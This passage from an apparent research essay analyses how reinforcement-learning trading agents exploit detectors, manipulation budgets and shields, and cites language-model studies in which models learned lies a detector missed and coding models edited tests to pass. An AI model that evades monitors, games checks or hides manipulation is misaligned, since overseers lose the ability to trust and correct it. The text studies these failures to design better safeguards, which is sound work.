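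However, the order-book traders, which are the ones that spoofing deceives, lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest policy. The fastest of them gained 1,985 with the honest policy but lost 12,070 with action reranking, close to the 14,827 it lost against the hand-written spoofer. The gains and losses look like those of spoofing on a smaller scale.

The guided agents also earned more than their manipulation scores would suggest. Action reranking cut the mean score to about 6% of the unguided learner's. If profit above the honest level had fallen in the same proportion, the agent would have earned about 4,000 a day, but it earned 21,871. It may have found honest profits that the other agents missed, or manipulation that the detector scored low. We can't tell which from the averages. A record of how often its bids were filled, and whether it cancelled them just after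 selling, would be better evidence.

The guidance also left a reason to spoof. Without guidance, the learner earned about 120 times as much as the honest policy, so reward shaping would have to remove more than 99% of that profit to make honest trading the better choice. Action reranking never fully excludes an action, since even a fully flagged one, with a score of 1, keeps a weight of e⁰ = 1. If honest trading had a value of 3, its weight would be e³, or about 20, and the agent would still choose a fully flagged spoof about 4.7% of the time. The exact figure depends on how the designer scales rewards.

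### How many false alarms to expect

The test data contained about 505,000 clean sequences, so the 36 false alarms amount to about one in 14,000. At that rate, an honest trader that produces 10,000 sequences a day would set off about 0.7 false alarms a day, or 178 a year. A firm that wanted to excuse only these false alarms might set d = 0.7.

Most of its flags would then be wrong, even though more than 99% of the flags in Byrd's test were right, because spoofing is much rarer here. It made up 3.2% of the test data, but the trader in the running example spoofs only once in fifty days. If each spoof produces one flagged sequence, only about one flag in 37 is correct. The firm could truthfully report that nearly all the flags on its trader were mistakes, even though the trader spoofed five times a year.

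### How an allowance for errors pays for manipulation

A budget for false alarms would work if the false-alarm rate were fixed and the firm knew it exactly. If the budget d equals the false-alarm rate f, an honest trader already uses all of it, so any spoofing would exceed it as long as the detector flags spoofing more often than honest trading.

The false-alarm rate depends partly on how the trader behaves. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned detector on simulated honest traders. The detector flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large market-maker and none of 400 sessions by four other kinds of honest trader. A firm that set its budget from the 3% average would give four of the five kinds of trader an allowance they didn't need.

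An optimiser can create such an unused allowance for itself. Suppose the trader in the running example can also trade cautiously, which earns slightly less but never sets off a false alarm:

| Conduct | Profit per day | Expected flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest trading | 3 | 0.02 |
| Cautious honest trading | 2.9 | 0 |
| Spoofing | 10 | 1 |

The firm sets d = 0.02 to cover the false alarms from ordinary trading. Trading that way every day earns 3 and uses the whole budget. The optimal policy, however, trades cautiously on 98% of days and spoofs on the other 2%:

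> 0.98 × 2.9 + 0.02 × 10 = 3.042

This also produces 0.02 flags a day. The trader has avoided every false alarm and used the allowance for spoofing, because a flag earns more when it comes from spoofing. It would do this as long as cautious trading cost less than about 0.14 a day in profit. The firm still logs five flags a year, but all five are now for actual spoofing.

With the budget of 0.7, the trader could make room for spoofing by sending fewer orders. If it can earn its usual honest profit with 5,000 sequences a day, it will set off only about 0.36 false alarms a day, which leaves enough of the budget for roughly 85 spoofs a year.

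A statistician might try to recover the true rate of spoofing from the rate of flags:

> p = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

For the cautious trader, the firm would enter a flag rate of 0.02, f = 0.02 and t = 1, and the formula would give zero. The formula fails because the firm measured f on a trader that behaved differently.

### Manipulation that the detector misses

Manipulation that the detector misses doesn't count against the budget. If the detector catches 80% of spoofs at random and makes no false alarms, a budget of five flags allows 6.25 spoofs on average. That measurement error would be tolerable, but the misses are unlikely to be random. A detector tends to miss particular kinds of manipulation, and a profit-seeking trader has a reason to prefer them. If the trader finds a kind that the detector never flags, it can use it every day without spending any of the budget.

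Some of these methods needn't resemble spoofing. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained made money from the price impact of its own purchases and placed no false orders. A detector trained only on sequences of placing and cancelling orders would have no examples of that strategy in its training data. The firm therefore couldn't use the detector's miss rate on Byrd's hand-programmed spoofer, about one in 17,000, to estimate how often it would miss such an agent.

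*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a generative model learned both to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as market-making. Nandi and colleagues found that an automated search could produce strategies that gained from moving the simulated price without triggering any of their rule-based alarms. They conclude that an absence of alerts doesn't establish compliance.

### Detectors as training signals

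Researchers have studied the same problem in language models, where a detector of lying or cheating can supply part of the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a convincing lie, and expensive reviewers, who recognise it. A detector sends suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers. The reward is 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that the detector catches, and 2 for a lie that it misses.

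If the detector caught a fraction t of lies at random, the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3t, which would exceed the reward for honesty only when t was below one third. But models trained by a method that lets them try out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time even when the detector caught close to 70% of lies in the original data, because they had learned to produce the lies that it missed. With detectors that caught over 90%, training usually produced honest models. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers couldn't experiment like this, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A reinforcement learner in a simulated market experiments constantly, so it is closer to the models that learned to evade the detector.

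Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *HACKTRACE*. They trained a coding model that could pass tests by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. The reward was 1 for passing, minus their cheating detector's score multiplied by a penalty weight. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats, partly because they prompted the model to pass "by any means necessary". With penalty weights of 2 or 10, their detector reduced that share to between 1% and 5%, and the model produced more honest solutions.

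A weak penalty, with a weight of 0.5, did much less. Cheating stayed at 81% because even a cheat the detector fully recognised earned more than an honest failure. The same is true of any penalty below the trader's shadow price of 7.

Jiang and colleagues also compared detectors trained to recognise any attempt to cheat with detectors trained only on successful cheats. When the model could edit the tests, the detectors trained only on successes were poor at telling attempts from honest work, and some did far worse than chance. Training on all attempts nearly eliminated the problem. A trading firm therefore has a practical reason to label failed manipulation as manipulation, as well as the legal reason that Article 15 covers attempts.

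One weaker detector, however, became unreliable when it served as the penalty. After further training, cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions.

### Human review of each flag

The simplest way to separate false alarms from manipulation is to check each flag by hand and count only confirmed cases against the budget. At 0.7 false alarms a day, this would take little work. The firm would then no longer need a positive d to allow for false alarms. If it kept one anyway, the budget would be much harder to explain as anything but permission to manipulate, which affects what the firm can claim not to have known.

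*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) already calls for such checks, with trained staff analysing what automated surveillance finds. Reviewers will make mistakes too, particularly about intent, but they can look at news, other trades and the firm's wider position, none of which was available to Byrd's detector.

With review, the firm can also use a more sensitive detector. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. If a spoofing detector had the same trade-off, the firm in the example would have to check about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10. Without review, the higher rate would be hard to tolerate, because a trader that had to avoid every flag might have to stop trading.

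Timing is a bigger limitation on a live market. Ashton points out that trading decisions can be too fast for a human to monitor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) provides for market abuse alerts on the following day, by which time the trader has misled other people. Review can still correct the policy before it trades again, and it works better in a simulator, where a delay harms nobody. Early in training, though, an unguided agent may set off thousands of alarms a day, so the firm might have to check only a sample.

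Checking flagged sequences doesn't reveal the spoofs the detector missed. The firm could also review unflagged sequences at random, but five spoofs a year among 10,000 sequences a day is one in 500,000. If the detector missed all of them, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million sequences for a 95% chance of finding one.

A second detector that plays no part in training is more practical. When cheating returned in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a detector kept out of training still flagged 96% of the cheats. The firm would have to keep the second detector's score out of the reward, because a trader trained against both detectors could learn to manipulate in ways that both miss.

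## Setting the budget to zero

A firm that doesn't want its trader to use a manipulation budget can set the budget to zero. The daily problem in the running example is then to maximise 3 + 7p subject to p ≤ 0. The only solution is p = 0, so the trader earns 750 a year, 35 less than its expected earnings with a budget of 0.02. The five plans that satisfied the annual budget now fail, because each involves five acts of spoofing on average.

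The constraint still limits an average, and averaging caused most of the trouble with a positive budget. At zero, that trouble disappears.

### Why an average of zero leaves no exceptions

Let C be the number of acts of manipulation in a year. C is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the trader manipulates at all, so

> E[C] ≥ P(C ≥ 1)

If E[C] = 0, the probability of even one manipulative act must also be 0, because costs are never negative and clean histories therefore can't offset bad ones. Conversely, a trader that never manipulates has an expected cost of 0. An expected-cost constraint with d = 0 is thus an almost-sure constraint, which requires zero cost with probability one.

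Discounting doesn't weaken the result. Every weight γᵗ is positive, so a discounted sum of non-negative costs has an expectation of zero only if each cost is zero with probability one. A trader that could spoof three times from step 500 under a ceiling of 0.02 can't spoof even once under a ceiling of zero, even at step 5,000. Ganai and colleagues prove the same equivalence for each starting state. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this equivalence to turn an almost-sure problem into a CMDP that existing software can handle.

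The proof requires that costs can't be negative. If a designer gave the trader a credit of −1 for supplying liquidity on a quiet day, the trader could spoof once, earn one credit and have a total cost of zero. Gan and Mandal allow costs between −1 and 1, so a zero limit in their model is not necessarily a ban. The proof also requires the limit to apply to the total cost, because a long-run average can be zero after any finite number of violations.

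A designer can also limit the cost at each step, which is called a peak constraint. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) contrasts this with Altman's limit on the average over an episode. If an act of manipulation has a cost of 1, a peak limit of 0.02 on the actual cost bans manipulation completely, while a limit of 0.02 on the daily average permits five acts a year.

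*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a strict constraint, under which the highest cost along the whole path must stay within the limit with probability one. It then replaces this with a limit on the expected peak cost, because the strict constraint requires predicting future states and can be pessimistic. With costs of 0 and 1, the expected peak cost equals E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the first violation. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.02 would allow a trader to manipulate with certainty from step 390 onwards, so the limit on the expected peak cost must also be zero.

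### Solving a small problem by deletion

When the designer knows all the states, actions and possible transitions, a zero budget is easy to enforce. Suppose that each morning a trader can buy a few shares, buy many shares or spoof, and that the firm requires it to sell everything by the close. Selling a few shares never disturbs the market. Selling many is harmless on 99 afternoons in 100, but on the other one the market is thin and the sale would push the closing price to an artificial level, which the cost signal counts as manipulation. The designer then proceeds as follows:

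1. Delete every action that could itself incur a cost. This removes spoofing in the morning and the large sale on a thin afternoon.
2. Find any state with no actions left. A trader with many shares on a thin afternoon is in one, because it has to sell and can't do so cleanly.
3. Delete every action that could lead to such a state, however unlikely that is. This removes the large purchase.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
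5. Maximise profit over the actions that remain.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, describe an algorithm that learns these deletions from experience. It rules out an action if there is any chance that it causes damage, their term for a violation, or leads to a state where every action does. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, generalise the idea to budgets above zero by calculating the smallest budget k that makes an action safe:

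> k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available in that state, and damage is 1 if the step could involve a violation and 0 otherwise. In the example, the small purchase has k = 0, while the large purchase and the spoof both have k = 1. A trader with no budget can take only actions with k = 0.

The formula contains no probabilities, so a large purchase that led to trouble once in a million days would have the same k as a spoof that was certain to occur. An expected-cost budget of 0.02 would permit the large purchase every day, because its expected cost is 0.01. A zero budget can therefore rule out useful conduct because of a remote risk. In this case, the firm could let the trader hold shares overnight. The trader would then have a way to get through the thin afternoon without manipulation, and the large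 purchase would be allowed again.

After the deletions, the designer has an ordinary Markov decision process, so the trader no longer needs to randomise.

Real trading problems are too large for this. Byrd's detector processed twenty actions at a time, and with six possible actions there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of that length. The designer therefore needs a method that generalises from a sample, and a zero budget causes difficulties for such methods.

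### Why standard methods struggle at zero

Much of the theory of constrained learning assumes Slater's condition, which holds when at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. If the budget is 0.02, an honest trader satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.02, because its expected cost is zero. If the budget is zero, no policy can satisfy the condition, because costs are never negative.

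Algorithms use the margin to limit how high the multiplier λ can go. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) contains the bound

> λ ≤ (best permitted profit − profit of a strictly safe policy) / margin

In the running example, this is (3.14 − 3) / 0.02 = 7, which equals the shadow price. At a budget of zero it becomes 0/0. The best permitted profit also isn't known in advance. If an algorithm instead uses an upper limit of 10 on daily profit, its bound is (10 − 3) / 0.02 = 350. With a budget of 0.0002 the bound is 35,000, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) and *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) also divide by the margin, so their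 bounds fail in the same way.

A finite penalty can still work. With a zero budget and a penalty of λ per act, the trader maximises 3 + (7 − λ)p, so honesty is the best choice for any λ above 7. In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory guarantees that some finite penalty is enough if at least one policy has zero cost, but the designer still has to find out how large the penalty must be.

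The penalty has to exceed the largest gain available from manipulation, not just the typical gain. In the earlier variation, where the order book is thin on 1% of days, spoofing on a thin day gains 27. If a firm set the penalty at 10 because the shadow price was also 7 in that variation, the trader would still spoof on every thin day, about 2.5 times a year. If no thin day occurred in training, the firm would have no warning of this.

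Sometimes no finite penalty eliminates manipulation. Suppose the trader can choose the size x of its false order, which adds √x to its profit, and the cost signal is x instead of 1 or 0. With a penalty of λ, the most profitable size after the penalty is 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. It is about 0.005 when λ is 7 and 0.0000005 when λ is 700. Setting the cost signal to 1 for any false order, however small, solves this problem and fits the law better.

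Learning algorithms usually don't fix λ but adjust it as they go:

> new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d)

With d = 0.02, λ falls whenever the trader is below its budget. With d = 0, λ can only rise or stay the same, as Wagner and colleagues point out. If λ starts too low, the trader may manipulate for a long time while it climbs, and λ can't come back down if it climbs too far. An excessive λ is harmless in the running example, where honest trading never incurs a cost. But if the detector sometimes flags honest orders, λ keeps rising until the trader avoids everything that might be flagged, which could mean it stops trading.

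*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier, which stays finite if the constraint can be satisfied from that state and grows without limit if it can't. This could help a designer find infeasible states, such as the afternoon with thin trading, although in practice the designer has to choose an arbitrary cutoff above which a multiplier counts as infinite.

### How well zero-cost training works

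Another common method, constrained policy optimisation, ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible whenever it can't find a zero-cost policy close to the current one. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can lead to a safe policy with a needlessly low reward. In a trading version of their example, an agent often spoofs when it holds stock. The quickest way to reduce its cost is to stop buying stock, so it may never learn to sell without spoofing.

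Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible cut in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that, in finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the best reward available at zero cost.

Wagner and colleagues tested a practical version on simulated robots against ten existing methods, all with a cost limit of zero. It avoided violations in 98% to 100% of episodes on three easier tasks, but in only 66% to 79% on four harder ones. Some of the other methods were safer on the harder tasks, but they mostly earned very low or negative rewards. No method came close to perfect safety on those tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to infrequent cost signals and noise in the estimates.

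So telling an agent to keep cost at zero doesn't guarantee that its trained policy will do so. A trader that violated the rules in 34% of its daily episodes would do so on about 85 days a year. These figures don't predict how a trading agent would perform, since a robot crossing a crowded area has a harder task than a trader that can always decline to trade. Still, a firm would have to test its trained policy rather than rely on the specified budget.

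Wagner and colleagues also gave the ten existing methods a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the policies used the larger allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and safety again clearly declined.

### A small chance at every decision

Many policies can't meet a budget of zero because they give every action some probability. A neural network often converts its scores into probabilities proportional to e^score, which is always positive. Training such a network can make spoofing very unlikely but can't rule it out.

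Suppose a trader makes 10,000 decisions a day and has a 0.00001 chance of spoofing at each one. Its chance of spoofing at least once that day is

> 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Over a year, the agent would spoof about 25 times on average, five times as often as under the original budget. To reduce the chance of any spoofing in a year to 1%, the firm would need to lower the probability of spoofing to about 0.000000004 per decision. That would be hard to confirm by testing, since the firm would have to observe about 750 million decisions without a single spoof to be 95% confident that the probability was that low.

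This calculation assumes that "spoof" is a single action the policy can choose. A policy that has to combine several ordinary orders to spoof is less likely to do so by accident, because it would have to make several unlikely choices in the right sequence.

A firm can remove the accidents by making the deployed policy always take its most probable action, but this doesn't change what the policy has learned. If spoofing is the most probable action in some rare state, the policy will spoof every time it reaches that state.

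### Action masks and shields

An action mask gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero. It works in four steps:

1. Before the policy chooses, a separate program determines which actions the rules permit in the current state.
2. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The policy draws its action from those that remain.

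In the running example, the mask removes "spoof" and leaves honest trading with probability one. Byrd's action reranking was a softer version of this, making flagged actions less likely without excluding them.

A mask is practical when the trader chooses from a short list of actions. Real orders vary in size and price, so there may be too many possible actions to check beforehand. A shield checks only the action the policy proposes, then allows, changes or blocks it before it reaches the market. The trader's compliance then depends on the shield's rules and market information, but not on how well training went.

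### A shield tested on a simulated trader

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, added a shield to a reinforcement-learning trader. The trader had to sell 100,000 shares in a 390-minute day on two simulated exchanges, at prices as close as possible to the starting price. More than 1,100 simulated traders made up the rest of the market.

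The trader had to obey three rules. It could not sell more than 10% of an exchange's volume in any minute, offer to sell far below the best bid, or trade with itself. Each minute, the system did the following:

1. The policy proposed a number of shares and a lowest acceptable price for each exchange.
2. If the number was more than 10% of the exchange's recent volume, the shield reduced it to 10%.
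3. If the price was too far below the best bid, the shield raised it to the lowest permitted price.
4. The shield sent the adjusted orders to the exchanges.
5. During training, the system also deducted a penalty if the original proposal would have broken a rule, to discourage the policy from proposing it again.

Borjigin and He allowed the agent only to sell, so it could never trade with itself and the shield did not need to prevent self-trading. This restriction is the most secure of the three protections because it leaves the agent unable to break the rule.

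The agent trained for 4,000 simulated days and was tested for 100. The costs below are shortfalls from the starting price, in hundredths of a percent. Of the two fixed schedules, one spreads the sale evenly over time and the other in proportion to expected volume.

| Strategy | Cost | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with shield | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0.0 |
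| Learner without shield | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Schedule based on volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| Even schedule | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0.0 |

The shield therefore removed every recorded violation, and the extra cost of 0.10 was not statistically significant. Trading with the shield cost more in other conditions. When Borjigin and He removed half of the market-makers and random traders, the cost with the shield rose to 3.1, compared with 3.0 for a learner that often broke the cap. A 5% cap in the normal market raised the cost to about 3.5.

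The violation counts call for some caution because they can't have included every strategy's breaches of the volume cap. A fifth strategy, which sold everything immediately, accounted for nearly 100% of a minute's volume, but the published results show no violations for it. The shield also relied on an estimate of each exchange's volume, so if trading suddenly slowed, an order within 10% of recent volume could exceed 10% of the actual volume.

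Borjigin and He also switched the shield off partway through some runs. In one run, when the market became busy, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the cap. Penalties during training hadn't removed its tendency to break the rules when that was profitable. A firm using such an agent would depend completely on the shield, and a software fault could expose the market to whatever trades the policy proposed.

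They also propose giving regulators a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that every order obeyed the rules without revealing the orders. They simulated this step and generated no actual proofs. Such a proof would cover only the programmed rules, and none of the three prohibited spoofing.

### What a shield can do about spoofing

A shield can enforce a volume cap by comparing one order with a recent total, but to detect spoofing it has to store the trader's recent orders and apply a rule to the whole sequence.

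The shield's effect depends on when it intervenes. If it blocks the final cancellation, other traders have already seen the false bids and the price has already moved. This may still discourage spoofing, since the bids remain open and the trader may have to buy back shares it has just sold. If the shield blocks the sale while the bids are open, the trader can't profit from the higher price, but the bids may still mislead others.

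The shield could prevent the false signal altogether by refusing any bid while the trader has shares to sell. But this would also stop honest market-making, which involves bidding and offering at the same time. A ban on cancellations would have a similar problem, because an honest trader may need to withdraw a bid when news arrives. Byrd's learner that couldn't cancel orders earned far less than the guided learners that could. Some of the difference may have come from manipulation, though, so we don't know how much honest profit such a ban would prevent.

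The sell-only agent in Borjigin and He's experiment couldn't carry out Byrd's scheme, because it couldn't place false bids. But if another algorithm at the same firm were buying, the agent could lower the price for it by placing large false offers. A shield that checks only one agent's orders would miss this. Borjigin and He suggest a shared record of all the firm's live orders to prevent self-trading between algorithms, and a spoofing shield would need one too.

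A profit-maximising trader will also tend to go as far as the shield's rules allow. The shielded agent's largest share of volume was 9.8%, just below the cap of 10%. That is fine when the cap is the actual rule. But if a shield tried to prevent spoofing by blocking any cancellation in a bid's first five seconds, the trader could learn to cancel after six. The American ban depends on intent and the European definition on misleading effects, so neither makes a false bid lawful after a certain number of seconds.

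A firm could instead have the shield block any order that a trained detector flags as suspicious. The trader could still manipulate the market in ways that the detector misses.

### Violations while the trader is learning

A learning agent normally learns that an action is forbidden by trying it. The algorithm in *Assured RL* starts with every action marked safe and deletes one after it causes damage. In the running example, the trader would have to spoof once before the algorithm deleted spoofing. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and if each state has its own version of spoofing, the trader might have to spoof 1,024 times to learn to avoid them all.

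Learning takes longer if an action is only sometimes harmful. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an algorithm can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps, but it must trade off how quickly it finds them against how often it encounters unsafe events.

Wagner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that training happens in a simulator or other controlled environment. A firm that trains on a live exchange can't make that assumption, and Article 15 has no exception for an algorithm that is still learning.

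Some recent algorithms achieve what researchers call zero constraint violation during training, which means that no policy exceeds the cost threshold, though its cost may be above zero. If the threshold is an expected five acts of spoofing a year, a trader could spoof five times in every year of training and still have zero violations.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the strongest recent results. Its algorithm explores by estimating reward optimistically and stays safe by estimating cost pessimistically. With high probability, every policy it uses stays within its limits from the first episode to the last. The guaranteed gap between its final policy and the best permitted one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so training for four times as many episodes halves it.

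The algorithm must start with a policy that is known to be strictly below the limit, along with that policy's costs. Li and colleagues also have a version for when the costs are unknown, which still avoids violations, and one for when the policy is unknown too, which allows a limited total violation. All three require that some policy be strictly below the limit, so none of their guarantees covers a budget of zero.

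The running example shows why exploration needs a positive budget. Suppose the firm wants to try a new pattern of orders but doesn't know whether it is manipulative. With a budget of 0.02, the trader can use the pattern on 2% of days and trade honestly on the rest, which keeps it within budget even if the pattern is manipulative every time. After about 150 trials without a violation, the firm could be 95% confident that the pattern's violation rate was below 0.02, and the trader could start using it every day. With a budget of zero, the trader can't risk the first trial, and no number of clean trials would prove that the rate is exactly zero.

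Learning from past records avoids new violations, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) train a policy on recorded data and aim for a stricter limit than the real one, so that small estimation errors don't cause a violation. A designer can't make a limit of zero stricter. Chen, Zhang and Wen also prove that Slater's condition is necessary for any method of this kind to guarantee zero constraint violation.

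Their result concerns a learner that has to infer costs from data. A firm may already know that some conduct, such as sending no orders, is not manipulative, and can restrict its trader to such conduct. The trader could still learn which permitted actions earn the most by trading on a live exchange. It could not use live trading to find out whether an unfamiliar pattern of orders is manipulative, so the firm would have to determine that beforehand.

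## Limiting the probability of manipulation

A firm that can't be sure its trader will never manipulate the market could instead promise that manipulation is unlikely. It would replace the budget for manipulative acts with a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation over a stated period at δ. Engineers use such limits when random disturbances make perfect safety impossible. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about humanoid and flying robots, describes a constraint that requires the system to stay in a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

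For a trader, the period could be one decision, one day or the whole year. If C is the number of manipulative acts in the year, the three versions are:

> per step: P(decision t is manipulative) ≤ δ, for every t
>
> per day: P(at least one act on day i) ≤ δ, for every i
>
> whole period: P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ

The period over which the probability is limited matters. If a trader makes 10,000 decisions a day, a per-step limit of 2% permits an expected 200 manipulative decisions a day.

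### A daily limit of 2%

In the running example, the expected cost for a day is the probability p that the trader spoofs, so a daily limit of 2% means p ≤ 0.02, the same as the original budget. The trader can again spoof an expected five times a year and earn 785.

The daily limit excludes some plans that satisfied the annual budget. Spoofing on every fiftieth day fails, because on those days the probability is 100%. But the single draw in January passes, because the limit restricts only the probability before the draw, when the trader has a 2% chance of spoofing on any given day of the year. To exclude this plan, the firm would have to reapply the limit each morning given what has happened so far, as Gan and Mandal's constraint does.

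A daily limit also does not restrict how often the trader spoofs within a day. A trader that could spoof profitably 20 times a day would do so all 20 times on each day it chose to spoof, for an expected 100 acts a year.

### A yearly limit of 2%

A yearly limit of 2% looks far stricter. A trader that made a fresh random choice every morning could spoof with a probability of only about 0.00008 a day. On average, it would spoof 0.02 times a year and earn an extra 0.14.

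The optimal policy does much better. The first spoof makes the year a violation, and further spoofs that year don't count against the limit. The trader should therefore concentrate its spoofing in as few years as possible, which the single draw in January achieves. Its 2% chance of spoofing on all 250 days meets the limit, but the trader still commits an expected five acts and earns 785.

Under the expected-cost budget, this plan was one of several equally good plans. Under the yearly limit, no other plan earns as much, because the expected number of acts can reach 5 only if the trader spoofs every day in each year that has any spoofing. The optimiser therefore chooses the plan with the worst possible bad year.

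Control engineers have met the same problem. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, report that standard policies for whole-period limits "invite constraint violations" when unsafe runs serve the controller's other goal, such as saving energy. Their example is a delivery robot that must reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route.

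Whole-period limits make more sense when a violation ends the run. They count only the first violation, which hardly matters for an aeroplane crash because the same aeroplane can't crash again. But a trader can spoof many times in the same period, and the limit doesn't count any spoofing after the first.

The firm could therefore make trading more like flying by shutting the trader down at its first spoof. Under the best policy, the trader would then trade honestly for 249 days and spoof with probability 2% on the last trading day of the year, since an earlier spoof would forfeit later profits. The expected number of spoofs would fall from 5 to 0.02 a year. This works only if the firm detects the first spoof immediately, which is hard to do.

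Schmid and colleagues change the objective instead. They minimise the cost function over safe runs only, because the battery a drone saves is of no value if it crashes. In their simulation, the average energy used in successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The trading equivalent would be to give the trader no credit for any year in which it manipulates. An honest year would be worth 750 and a year with any spoofing would be worth nothing, so the trader would never choose to spoof. But if it spoofed by accident in March, nothing it did for the rest of the year would earn credit, so it would have no reason to trade honestly until January.

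Some formulations limit both the number of acts and the probability of exceeding that number. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), each constraint has its own cost, budget d and permitted violation probability δ. With d = 5 for the year and δ = 2%, the trader could spoof five times in 98% of years and every day in the other 2%. The expected number of acts would be 9.9 a year, nearly twice the original allowance.

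### How the limits are related

Markov's inequality connects expected-cost budgets with chance constraints. For any count that can't be negative,

> P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

With an expected five acts a year, Markov's inequality limits the chance of ten or more to at most 50%, and the chance of 250 to at most 2%. The inequality uses only the average, so its bounds must hold even for the worst plan with that average. The trader that randomises daily has only a 3% chance of ten or more acts, but the trader that makes a single draw in January has a 2% chance of 250, which is exactly the bound.

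At k = 1, the inequality gives the lower half of a useful pair of bounds. The upper half holds because the year has only 250 days:

> P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] ≤ 250 × P(C ≥ 1)

If a policy has an expected five acts of manipulation a year, its probability of violating the ban at least once that year is between 2% and 100%, and the plans for the year cover that whole range. Conversely, limiting that probability to 2% guarantees only that the expected number of acts is at most five.

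A firm that already has software for expected-cost problems can use the first half of the bounds to enforce a yearly limit. If it sets the annual budget to 0.02 acts, the chance of any violation can't exceed 2%. But meeting the 2% limit doesn't guarantee meeting the budget, since the January draw meets the limit with 250 times as many expected acts as the budget allows. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that an expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one, although the two aren't equivalent.

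### Limiting the worst years

A chance constraint restricts how often bad years occur but not how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks know as expected shortfall, measures the second. At the 2% level, it is the average cost in the worst 2% of outcomes. The plans below all have the same expected cost:

| Plan for the year | Expected acts | Chance of at least one act | Average acts in the worst 2% of years |
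|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof on every fiftieth day | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Spoof each day with probability 0.02 | 5 | 99.4% | about 11 |
| Draw once in January | 5 | 2% | 250 |

The last two columns rank the plans in opposite orders. If the firm caps the average in the worst 2% of years at five acts, the January draw would have to use a probability of 0.04% instead of 2%, which would reduce the expected number of acts to 0.1 a year. Spoofing on every fiftieth day would still satisfy the cap and earn 785. CVaR therefore removes the reward for concentrating manipulation in a few years, but a positive cap lets the trader manipulate moderately every year.

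A cap below one act is much stricter. If 2% or more of years contained an act, the worst 2% would average at least one, so the cap keeps the chance of any violation in a year under 2%. In this example, it is equivalent to an annual budget of just under 0.02 expected acts. A cap of zero is a complete ban, because if the worst years contain no acts, no other year can contain one.

### Probability thresholds for an absolute prohibition

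Moral philosophers have argued about whether an absolute prohibition can include a probability threshold. An absolutist holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. But people often don't know whether they are about to commit such an act. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three rules the absolutist might adopt. The first forbids any act with the slightest chance of being a violation, which would rule out nearly everything. The second forbids an act only if it is certain to be a violation, so it would rarely apply. The remaining option is to forbid an act, whatever its benefits, if its chance of being a violation is above some threshold t.

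Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that the threshold fails when acts are combined. In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. Shooting a deliberate killer is right, but shooting someone who doesn't know about the danger is absolutely forbidden. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permitted, but shooting both skiers is forbidden because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 15.4%.

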